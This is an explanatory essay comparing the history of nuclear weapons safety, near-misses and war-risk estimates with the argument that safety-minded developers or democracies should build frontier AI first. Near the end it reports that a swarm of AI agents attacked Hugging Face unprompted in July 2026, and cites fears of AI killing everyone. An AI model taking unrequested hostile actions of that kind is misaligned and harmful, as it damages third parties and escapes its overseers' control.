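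According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower also insisted that commanders not pass the authority down without his specific approval. Ellsberg, who studied the Pacific command for RAND, later wrote that its head, Admiral Harry Felt, had passed it down without that approval. For part of most days, Felt's headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington and with the ships and bases further west. If Ellsberg was right, officers well below the people Eisenhower had chosen could have believed on an ordinary day that they had the authority, provided they also thought an attack had begun.

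The documents suggest Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson kept the arrangement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. They had a serious reason to, because if killing one man in Washington could have prevented any retaliation, the Soviet Union would have had more reason to try. Predelegation made deterrence more credible by making unauthorised war more likely, and nobody at the time could measure either effect.

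### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used the American record to compare two theories about dangerous technologies. High reliability theory, which Todd La Porte and others developed from studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control, holds that organisations can run hazardous systems almost without failure if their leaders put safety first, build in backups, train people to act on their own judgement and learn from mistakes. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and trouble spreads too fast to stop. Sagan added that people in organisations have their own interests, such as avoiding blame, which keep them from learning.

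Sagan found many dangerous incidents involving nuclear weapons that the official histories had missed or played down, even though these weapons look like an easy case for the reliability theory. Few organisations have had more money, discipline or reason to be careful. In October 1962, during the Cuban crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were hurrying to get the first Minuteman missiles ready. They improvised a way to launch them without the second control centre that the safety rules required.

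The Thule crash was more surprising because the bomber could have caused the false alarm it was there to prevent. The B-52 was watching the base's early warning radar so that, if the radar went silent, the Strategic Air Command would know whether the Soviet Union had attacked or the equipment had failed. If the bomber had crashed on the base and one of its bombs had exploded, headquarters would have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft at the same time, just as it would in a Soviet attack.

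La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had turned a description of how some organisations manage to be reliable into a rival theory. He and his colleagues had never claimed that the conditions they listed would guarantee safety. Near-misses are also a difficulty because both theories can explain them: one side can say that the safeguards worked, and the other that they nearly failed.

The falling accident rate gives the reliability theory some support, as does *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), a Sandia paper on the lessons its engineers took from accidents and tests. But the learning was slow and often needed a public disaster. The Air Force kept armed bombers in the air for two years after Palomares and stopped only after a second crash, on the territory of an ally that had banned nuclear weapons. Sagan's case is strongest here, because organisations learned from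 accidents that everyone could see but did much less about dangers that had not yet caused one.

### How the Soviet Union did it

Soviet leaders worried more about disloyal officers than about a decapitating attack, at least at first. After Stalin's death the armed forces gradually gained control of the weapons, but for years a special directorate, and by some accounts the KGB, kept many of the warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft. This made Soviet weapons slower to use and less likely to detonate by accident. The Soviet Union also does not seem to have routinely kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air.

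By the 1970s Soviet missiles were kept ready with their warheads attached, and Moscow relied on central control systems that could block a launch. To address the problem that had led Eisenhower to predelegation, it built Perimeter, or the "dead hand", which entered service in 1985. If sensors indicated nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the leadership failed, a command rocket could send launch orders to the remaining missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Perimeter as a precedent for automating launch decisions. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), however, the journalist David Hoffman describes duty officers in a deep bunker who would have had to make the final decision, so the system was closer to predelegating the launch decision to a few junior officers than to automating it.

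Soviet safety is much harder to judge. Two Soviet submarines sank with nuclear missiles aboard, in 1968 and 1986, and no accidental Soviet nuclear explosion has come to light. But Moscow treated accidents as state secrets and never published a list like the Pentagon's. Americans can learn about Goldsboro because they had a Congress, a press and eventually a Freedom of Information Act. These do not make a bomb safer in an accident, but they did put pressure on the Pentagon, notably in 1990.

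### Sharing safety with an enemy

An accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans as much as an accidental American one, so Washington had a reason to help make Soviet weapons safer. After Goldsboro, according to the Center for Defense Information, American officials encouraged the Soviet Union to add safety devices. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the new locks in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear about them. In 1971 the two governments agreed to guard against accidental or unauthorised use and to warn each other of accidents. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the United States has also shared safety principles and technology with its allies for many years, and later began to discuss safety with Russia.

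China got less American help. Hecker (2026), a former director of Los Alamos, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China was a latecomer and eager to learn when nuclear cooperation began after the political opening of the early 1970s. But the United States turned down Chinese interest in its locks in the 1990s, and accusations of Chinese spying ended most contact between the two countries' laboratories by 1999.

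Jeffrey Ding's 2024 article on these transfers, summarised in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), attributes the difference to the complexity of the technology and the degree of trust. A government can pass on the idea of a code lock in a speech, but an advanced lock is built deep into the weapon. Explaining it properly means revealing how the weapon works, and the other side has to reveal something about its own. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson and adds that earlier contact between experts made later cooperation possible.

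### Did being first buy time?

During the monopoly the American arsenal was very safe, but mainly because it was small, slow to assemble and in civilian hands. Most of the devices that protected later weapons did not yet exist and were little needed. Being first could have given the United States time in the 1950s, when it was far enough ahead to keep cores separate and bombers on the ground for longer without much risk. Instead it built more than 25,000 weapons before it ordered the first locks for those in Europe.

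The United States did not use its nuclear lead to slow down because its leaders did not know how large the lead was. The Air Force wanted armed bombers in the air to protect against a surprise missile attack, which it feared because of a supposed missile gap in the Soviet Union's favor.

Safety measures also made it easier to deploy more weapons. Kennedy's locks reduced the danger of leaving thousands of bombs with allied air forces, so he did not have to bring them home. Hatz reports a similar result from a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues (2022), in which investment in safety can raise the total risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. In the same model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, which supports the case for a long American lead. But the Soviet Union, which was behind in this race, kept many of its warheads in storage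 while the United States was flying its own around the Arctic.

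## How close did the world come to nuclear war, and what does survival show?

None of the American weapon accidents led anyone to launch a nuclear attack. In other episodes, someone believed that the enemy was attacking, or had some reason to believe it. A near-miss is an event that could have led to nuclear use but did not. Historians still argue about how close most of the famous near-misses came to nuclear use, because that depends on what people would have done next.

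### Cuba, October 1962

In the summer of 1962 Khrushchev began secretly sending nuclear missiles to Cuba. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, and eight days later Kennedy announced a naval blockade. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to take the missiles home. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

Neither leader wanted war, but neither fully controlled his forces. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without asking Moscow, killing the pilot. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace the same day. American planners preparing an invasion did not know that Soviet troops on the island had close to 100 short-range nuclear warheads.

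That night the submarine B-59 surfaced in the Atlantic to charge its batteries while American ships and aircraft hunted it. It was one of four submarines that had left Kola Bay on 1 October, each carrying a nuclear torpedo. The Americans did not know about the torpedoes either. According to the National Security Archive, aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower with searchlights on and fired cannon past it. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

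Much of this version comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines. Vadim Orlov, who ran B-59's radio intercept team, gave a different account to the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, who published it in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). In Orlov's account, Savitsky swore to sink the Americans even if his own crew died, then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov therefore places the dangerous moment before the submarine surfaced, rather than afterwards as Ketov does.

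Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, in 1997. He avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo and left out his own part, but he said that a captain in Savitsky's position could have instinctively dived and assumed he was at war. These accounts support the claim that a frightened captain with a nuclear weapon came close to misreading a signal as an attack, but not the popular story that Arkhipov alone vetoed a launch two other officers had approved.

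### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The American warning system produced several false alarms within a year. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes one on 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon told William Odom that a submarine off Oregon had launched a missile. Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wondered how to use his remaining four or five minutes.

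In the larger alarm of 9 November, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive. The Department of Defense's *False Alarm* explained to the president that the system had automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would run a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that within minutes officers had checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack.

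The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces the alarm to software that simulated an attack and had somehow moved from a test into the live display, not to a training tape loaded by mistake, as the press had reported. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, wrote that Brzezinski was a minute from waking Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. Odom's notes, which became public in 2020, cast doubt on whether the call to Brzezinski took place.

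In 1980 a fault in one NORAD component caused three false missile alerts. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) describes a six-second alarm on 28 May and one of about 30 minutes on 3 June. Routine messages that should have reported zero missiles reported 2 and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Engineers changed the program to catch the error if it recurred, but when it did on 6 June, the change did not catch it at once. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although the chip did not fail again when engineers tested it.

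The Senate's *Report on Recent False Alerts* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) found 147 false alarms in 18 months, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Those ICBM false alarms?* Four led to preliminary steps to protect American forces. Huessy argues in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* that the report disproves the claim that false warnings nearly caused a war, because commanders never convened the conference that follows a confirmed attack.

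Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that another false alert was possible but that the people reading the data would stop it from going too far. They did so each time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that these people were sceptical in November 1979 partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. Scott Sagan criticises Brown's confidence on the same basis. Had the alarm coincided with a crisis or a Soviet missile test, officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. The bombers could then have alarmed Soviet officers watching their own screens.

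### Autumn 1983

On 26 September 1983, in a bunker near Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov saw a warning that American missiles were on their way. He judged it false because it showed only five missiles, which made little sense as the start of a war, and because he did not trust the satellites, which had been in service for about a year. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the false alarm. Petrov later said he had been only about half sure.

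In the standard account, which The Conversation gives, Petrov broke protocol by not informing his superiors and so averted a panicked retaliation. But the historian Simon Miles writes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Petrov dismissed the alarm at once and that the General Staff in Moscow immediately accepted his conclusion. Miles argues that commanders would have been slower to disbelieve an expensive warning system if they had really expected an American attack. On this account Petrov was right, but others would have had to agree with him or overrule him before the Soviet Union responded.

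Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, reported that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real first strike. In 1990 a White House advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

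Miles used East German, Czechoslovak and other archives, and interviews with Soviet officials, to argue that NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise did not cause a Soviet war scare. Warsaw Pact intelligence knew the exercise's script in advance and treated it as routine. Soviet forces did go on higher alert, but they ended the alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear weapons, which is the opposite of what frightened commanders would do. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met on 15 and 24 November and talked mainly about domestic matters. Most of the case for a war scare rests on Gordievsky's account, and nobody has found the telegram he remembered.

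The strongest evidence on the other side concerns commanders in the field. Leonard Perroots, an American Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in reply to the Soviet one. In a 1989 memorandum, which the State Department published in 2021, he wrote that the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert had included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons. He asked what might have happened if American forces had also gone on alert. Two senior CIA officials replied that the episode was "worrisome" and that another officer in Perroots's place might have recommended a precautionary alert. After the memorandum appeared, Miles held to his view in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021). The State Department has since removed the memorandum from its official history, according to the National Security Archive, which has republished it.

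Miles has the better evidence on the Kremlin. A plan to strike first would have had to involve the Politburo, and there is no sign that it discussed one. Perroots asked about a different danger, two air forces raising their alerts in response to each other, and historians cannot assess that danger from the Politburo's records.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier ones, and Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, perhaps intended to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the message had not reached the operators. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The Russians saw that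 the rocket was heading away from them before it came down near Spitsbergen, about 24 minutes after launch.

Writers often call this the only time that a nuclear power's leader has activated the nuclear briefcase in response to a real warning. Sceptics suspect that Yeltsin, who was then fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, played up the incident. The case still shows that a warning can reach a president even when the other government has tried to prevent a misunderstanding.

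### Luck or safeguards?

In a 2014 study based on documents and interviews, Chatham House, a British research institute, concluded that the world had been lucky and that individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying instructions. Pelopidas, one of the study's four writers, has since argued that scholars treat a good outcome as proof of control and are therefore too confident that leaders can manage nuclear crises.

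Tertrais (2017), in *On the brink*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and judged that none had come very close to nuclear war. He credits the prudence of the people in charge. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, thinks there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as luck. Petrov's scepticism was good judgement, but a sceptical officer was on duty by chance. Arkhipov, the extra senior officer aboard B-59, happened to be sailing in that submarine rather than another. Tertrais would count both men as safeguards that worked, while Pelopidas would ask what happens when someone else is on duty.

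Safeguards offer less protection if they can fail together. If three independent checks each fail one time in ten, all three fail one time in a thousand. In September 1983, a launch would have required Petrov, the General Staff and the political leaders all to be mistaken. But in a crisis the checks are not independent, because fear, fatigue and the expectation of an attack weaken all of them at once. Tertrais's account fits the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 well, since they came in quiet weeks, but it fits Cuba much less well because the crisis itself led to Savitsky's mistake.

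Bennett, a political scientist, adds that the list of known close calls is biased and incomplete because governments keep so much secret. The submariners kept the B-59 story quiet for over thirty years. Bennett thinks a fuller list would help set a lower bound on the risk. But secrecy may hide safe outcomes too, because records of who dismissed an alarm, and how quickly, are often as secret as the alarm.

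### Estimates of the yearly risk

One way to estimate the risk of a war that has never happened is to split the path to it into steps and multiply their probabilities. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, did this in 2008. He counted three events in fifty years that might have set off a major crisis, or 6 per cent a year, and assumed that one in three would become as serious as the Cuban missile crisis. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that such a crisis would lead to nuclear use, and the same chance that nuclear use would grow into all-out war. Multiplied together, these figures give a risk of all-out war of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year.

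In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler published a more detailed model of how a false alarm could start a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They used a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a disaster through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The inputs were the rate of serious false alarms, the share of time the two countries spend in crisis, and the chance that leaders would believe an alarm and launch. The average estimated chance of such a war was roughly 1 to 2 per cent a year, depending on whether leaders might launch in calm times as well as in a crisis. The estimates ranged from well under 0.1 per cent to about 7 per cent.

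The Senate's figures show how such a model works. Four alarms led to preliminary action in 18 months, or about 2.7 a year. If the superpowers spend a fiftieth of their time in a serious crisis, one of these alarms will coincide with a crisis about every 19 years. If one in twenty of those overlaps led to a launch, the yearly risk would be 0.27 per cent, and if one in five did, it would be about 1.1 per cent. The alarm rate comes from records of an unusually bad period, while the share of time spent in crisis and the chance of a launch are guesses.

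Another way to estimate the risk is to ask people. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar polled specialists on proliferation, who on average gave a 29 per cent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the next ten years, or about 3.4 per cent a year. No attack happened, which is consistent with a 29 per cent forecast. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 forecasters, most of whom had strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave a 4.5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median forecaster gave 1 per cent.

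The table's last column is calculated as if each risk had applied in every year from 1949, when the world first had two nuclear powers, to 2026.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, low | All-out war after a Cuba-like crisis | 0.02% | 98% |
| Hellman, high | The same | 0.5% | 68% |
| Barrett and colleagues, average | US–Russian war by false alarm | 1–2% | 21–46% |
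| Expert survey, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | about 0.2% | 86% |
| Forecasters, 2024 | The same | about 0.05% | 96% |

The rows estimate different events, so their figures need not agree. Even so, the highest is a hundred times the lowest, and 77 peaceful years would not be surprising under any of them.

### What 77 years can rule out

If the chance of nuclear war is *p* every year, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years is (1 − *p*)⁷⁷. This is 46 per cent if the annual risk is 1 per cent, and 10 per cent if it is 3 per cent. At 5 per cent it is only 2 per cent, so a steady risk that high is hard to believe. The chance of avoiding war for 77 years falls below one in twenty only if the annual risk is above 3.8 per cent.

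Someone who thought in 1949 that the annual risk of nuclear war was equally likely to be 1 or 3 per cent should now favour 1 per cent by nearly five to one, because the chance of avoiding war until now was 46 per cent at the lower risk and 10 per cent at the higher. The evidence separates 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent much less clearly. At 0.1 per cent the chance of avoiding war was 93 per cent, so the odds only double in favour of the lower risk. The record is therefore evidence against a very high risk, but it hardly helps to distinguish a fairly high risk from a low one.

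The yearly risk has also varied, so a low average could include a short period of great danger. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser, reported that the president put the odds of war over Cuba "between one out of three and even", while McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later thought them no worse than one in a hundred. If Kennedy was right and every other year had carried no risk, the average since 1949 would be only about 0.5 per cent a year.

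### The missing observers

There may be a further problem with learning from survival. An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because only people in surviving worlds are there to look back at the record. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called one such effect the "anthropic shadow". Suppose a kind of catastrophe has a chance *P* of happening in some period, and a chance *s* of leaving anyone alive to study it. Among the histories that somebody can look back on, the share containing the catastrophe is

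*Ps* / (1 − *P* + *Ps*).

If a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of happening (*P*) and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it (*s*), only 9 per cent of the histories with survivors would include it. Survivors judging from their own past would greatly underestimate how common the catastrophe is, and by more if it were deadlier.

Nuclear war is a weaker case than the asteroid impacts and giant eruptions that Ćirković and colleagues mainly had in mind, because it would probably leave many people alive. The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that a war would have removed some of the people who would otherwise be alive today, either by killing them or by preventing their birth. The middle columns give the share of the remaining people who would have no nuclear war in their past.

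| Share of people a war would remove | Peaceful past, at 1% a year | Peaceful past, at 3% a year | Odds in favour of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 10% | 4.8 to 1 |
| Half | 63% | 17% | 3.6 to 1 |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 51% | 1.7 to 1 |
| All | 100% | 100% | Even |

A peaceful past is no evidence about the risk of nuclear war if such a war would kill everyone who could observe it, but it is still fairly good evidence for a lower rate of war if half of them would survive.

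Several critics deny that any correction is needed. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the comparison with ordinary survivorship bias. A common objection is that the argument for a correction counts only the people who exist and ignores how likely they were to exist. In the second row, an average of 73 per cent of the possible people are alive at a risk of 1 per cent a year, but only 55 per cent at 3 per cent. Finding yourself alive is therefore some evidence for the safer world. Multiplying each share by the matching figure gives 46 and 10 again, which restores exactly the original odds of 4.8 to 1.

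John Leslie, another philosopher, gave an example that supports the critics. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. Although he could not have observed his own death, he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Defenders of the anthropic shadow answer that the prisoner already existed before the shots, while our existence still depended on avoiding war. That reply has some force for a war that could have happened in the 1950s, before most people now living were born, but almost none for one that could have happened last year.

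The dispute over the anthropic shadow makes little practical difference for nuclear war. Even if we accept the shadow and assume that a war would have killed half of humanity, the probability of the lower rate falls only from 83 to 78 per cent. Bad guesses about the inputs to a fault tree can change an estimate much more than that.

### Which near-misses came from being first?

The false alarms depended least on which country got the bomb first. They required long-range missiles, a warning system and forces that an attack might destroy before they could be used, all of which any two nuclear rivals would have had by the 1970s. Petrov's alarm came partly from the Soviet Union's haste to field satellites of a kind the Americans had been using for more than ten years. If the Soviet Union had led, the United States might have had the less reliable system.

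The Cuban missile crisis has the clearest connection to the American nuclear lead. In 1962 the United States had far more weapons able to reach its enemy, and Khrushchev could narrow the gap cheaply by moving shorter-range missiles to Cuba. But that gap came more from the build-up of the 1950s and the larger American economy than from the head start of 1945. According to the National Security Archive, declassified files on the covert American campaign against Fidel Castro also support the Soviet and Cuban claim that the threat of an American invasion prompted the missile deployment. The United States could have threatened a nearby island even if it had been the second country to build the bomb.

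Able Archer rehearsed a policy that dated back to the years of the American monopoly. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war, much as American war plans of the late 1940s had relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army. If the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, in 1945, the United States would have lacked that option for a while, but the Soviet army would still have been larger, and Western Europe would still have wanted nuclear protection as soon as the Americans could provide it.

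The American programme also affected how long the world was exposed to such dangers. If it brought two-sided nuclear rivalry forward by six years, and the risk of nuclear war in those years was 1 per cent a year, it added about a 6 per cent chance of nuclear war. The annual risk was probably lower in the early years, when bombers took hours to arrive and there was more time to discover a mistake.

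## Who argues that safety-minded developers should build frontier AI first?

People who build artificial intelligence have made the "better us first" argument since at least 2015. One version is that a careful company should lead because a careless one otherwise would, and the other is that the United States and other democracies should lead because China otherwise would. Both versions concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and both assume that somebody will build it anyway.

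### The company version

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the top 50 or so researchers and give the technology to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation", and they helped found OpenAI later that year. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces Altman's email, which surfaced in a later lawsuit between the two men.

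Altman's email contains the first two premises of the case for the bomb, but no reason to think that Google would be a worse owner than anyone else. In September 2017, two of OpenAI's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that the goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship. But they had also begun to doubt that their own side would be a safe owner, and told Musk that the company structure he wanted would let him become a dictator too.

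OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. To address the danger of racing, it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The promise made OpenAI's position more consistent, because a company that wants to be first only for the sake of safety should be content for another careful company to win. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough, and no outsider could enforce the promise. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* nevertheless cites the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as evidence that the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

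Altman's *Our principles* (2026), published in April 2026, did not repeat the promise in OpenAI's charter to step aside for a safer competitor. Altman wrote that no AI laboratory can ensure a good future alone. He also expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes a little too far, since the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

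Altman's idea of the danger had also changed. On his blog that month he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. This removes the danger of a single bad owner, but many more people could misuse the technology. His example is models that make it easier to create a new pathogen, and he wants society-wide defences against them.

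Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, has a different reason for building frontier AI. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it argued that safety research needs the most advanced models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. A cautious developer that stayed far behind would therefore learn little. Anthropic admitted that this research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research, and released Claude to the public only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

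Anthropic's case for building frontier AI also depended on what it learned. It thought that making advanced AI safe might be easy, hard or practically impossible. If it was impossible, the company's job would be to produce the evidence and raise the alarm.

Anthropic later put the argument more plainly. It expects others to build powerful AI whatever it does, and would rather see "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than less careful developers. It called this "a calculated bet". A Hacker News commenter, kouteiheika, quoted the passage in order to attack it. kouteiheika objected to Anthropic's work for the American military and thought the real risk was that the rich and powerful would monopolise the technology. Brockman and Sutskever had raised much the same worry about Musk.

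In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit publicly to building more capable models only if it could meet safety standards. It then adopted a policy that included a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change follows from the bet on building frontier AI first, because a careful developer that stops alone lets others take the lead. But Anthropic's promise to pause is now weakest in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

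Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the "Race to the Top" he advocates means setting an example that competitors have to follow. He denies that the aim was ever to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Amodei admits that the example works better if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead to stay true to its mission.

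### The national version

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that the free world had to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before China did. He expected the US government to take charge of the work and thought a comfortable lead would leave time to deal with safety. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence.

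The companies made similar claims. In a post about its dispute with Musk, OpenAI called it "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI". The Wall Street Journal opinion article *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) called for strong export controls as well as faster development. In a 2026 paper on how the rivalry with China might look in 2028, Anthropic wrote that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment".

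American officials have used the race with China as a reason to regulate AI less. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples. The White House's AI Action Plan made "dominance" in a global race its main goal. Vice President Vance worried that if America paused to work on safety, Americans could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Hegseth's willingness to accept less care in order to lead differs from Anthropic's argument, which was that some developers should lead because they are careful.

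Amodei makes a more cautious case for a national lead. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, he said he still worried about racing. But if the United States and China were neck and neck at every stage, he thought it would be rational for both to keep pushing, and almost nothing would stop them. A country that is well ahead has room to slow down. The United States had the same opportunity with its nuclear lead in the 1950s, but it used that lead to build weapons much faster than it made them safe.

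Amodei also thinks democracies should limit their own use of AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The tools that worry him include swarms of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

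According to Desmarais, Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its AI. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. On 28 February OpenAI signed a military contract in Anthropic's place. The argument that "us" should build first therefore changes when "us" means the United States rather than a developer with its own safety rules, because the government can switch to a developer with fewer of them.

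### Who invokes the bomb

Some proponents refer to nuclear weapons directly, and others reason in the same way without mentioning them.

| Statement | Who should lead | Ahead of whom | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's email, 2015 | A new nonprofit project | Google | Manhattan Project |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | OpenAI, or another careful project | Less careful developers | None |
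| Anthropic, 2023 | Developers focused on safety | Less careful developers | Industrial and scientific revolutions |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The United States and its allies | China | Manhattan Project |
| US-China commission, 2024 | The United States | China | Manhattan Project |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | The United States and its allies | China | Space race |
| Amodei at Davos, January 2026 | Democracies | China | Selling nuclear weapons to North Korea |

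Altman and the commission used the Manhattan Project as a model for gathering talent and money quickly. Neither claimed that American first possession had made the nuclear age safer, which is the historical claim the argument depends on. TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026) reports that Amodei's comparison concerned the sale of advanced Nvidia chips to China. His point was about keeping a dangerous technology away from others, which both supporters and opponents of a race could accept.

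Altman has also cited the bomb to argue that AI is inevitable. Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear* reports that in 2019 he paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying, "Technology happens because it is possible." The bomb's history only partly supports this, since four of the five wartime programmes never got the resources to succeed.

### From racing to pacing

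In September 2026 several people at the leading companies said publicly that the race was going too fast. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not think it was clearly on track to solve the problem.

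In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. In January he had described even a substantial slowdown as "fundamentally untenable". He gave two reasons for the change. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. He linked to a July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", for the idea.

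Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Democracies would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. He now believes an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

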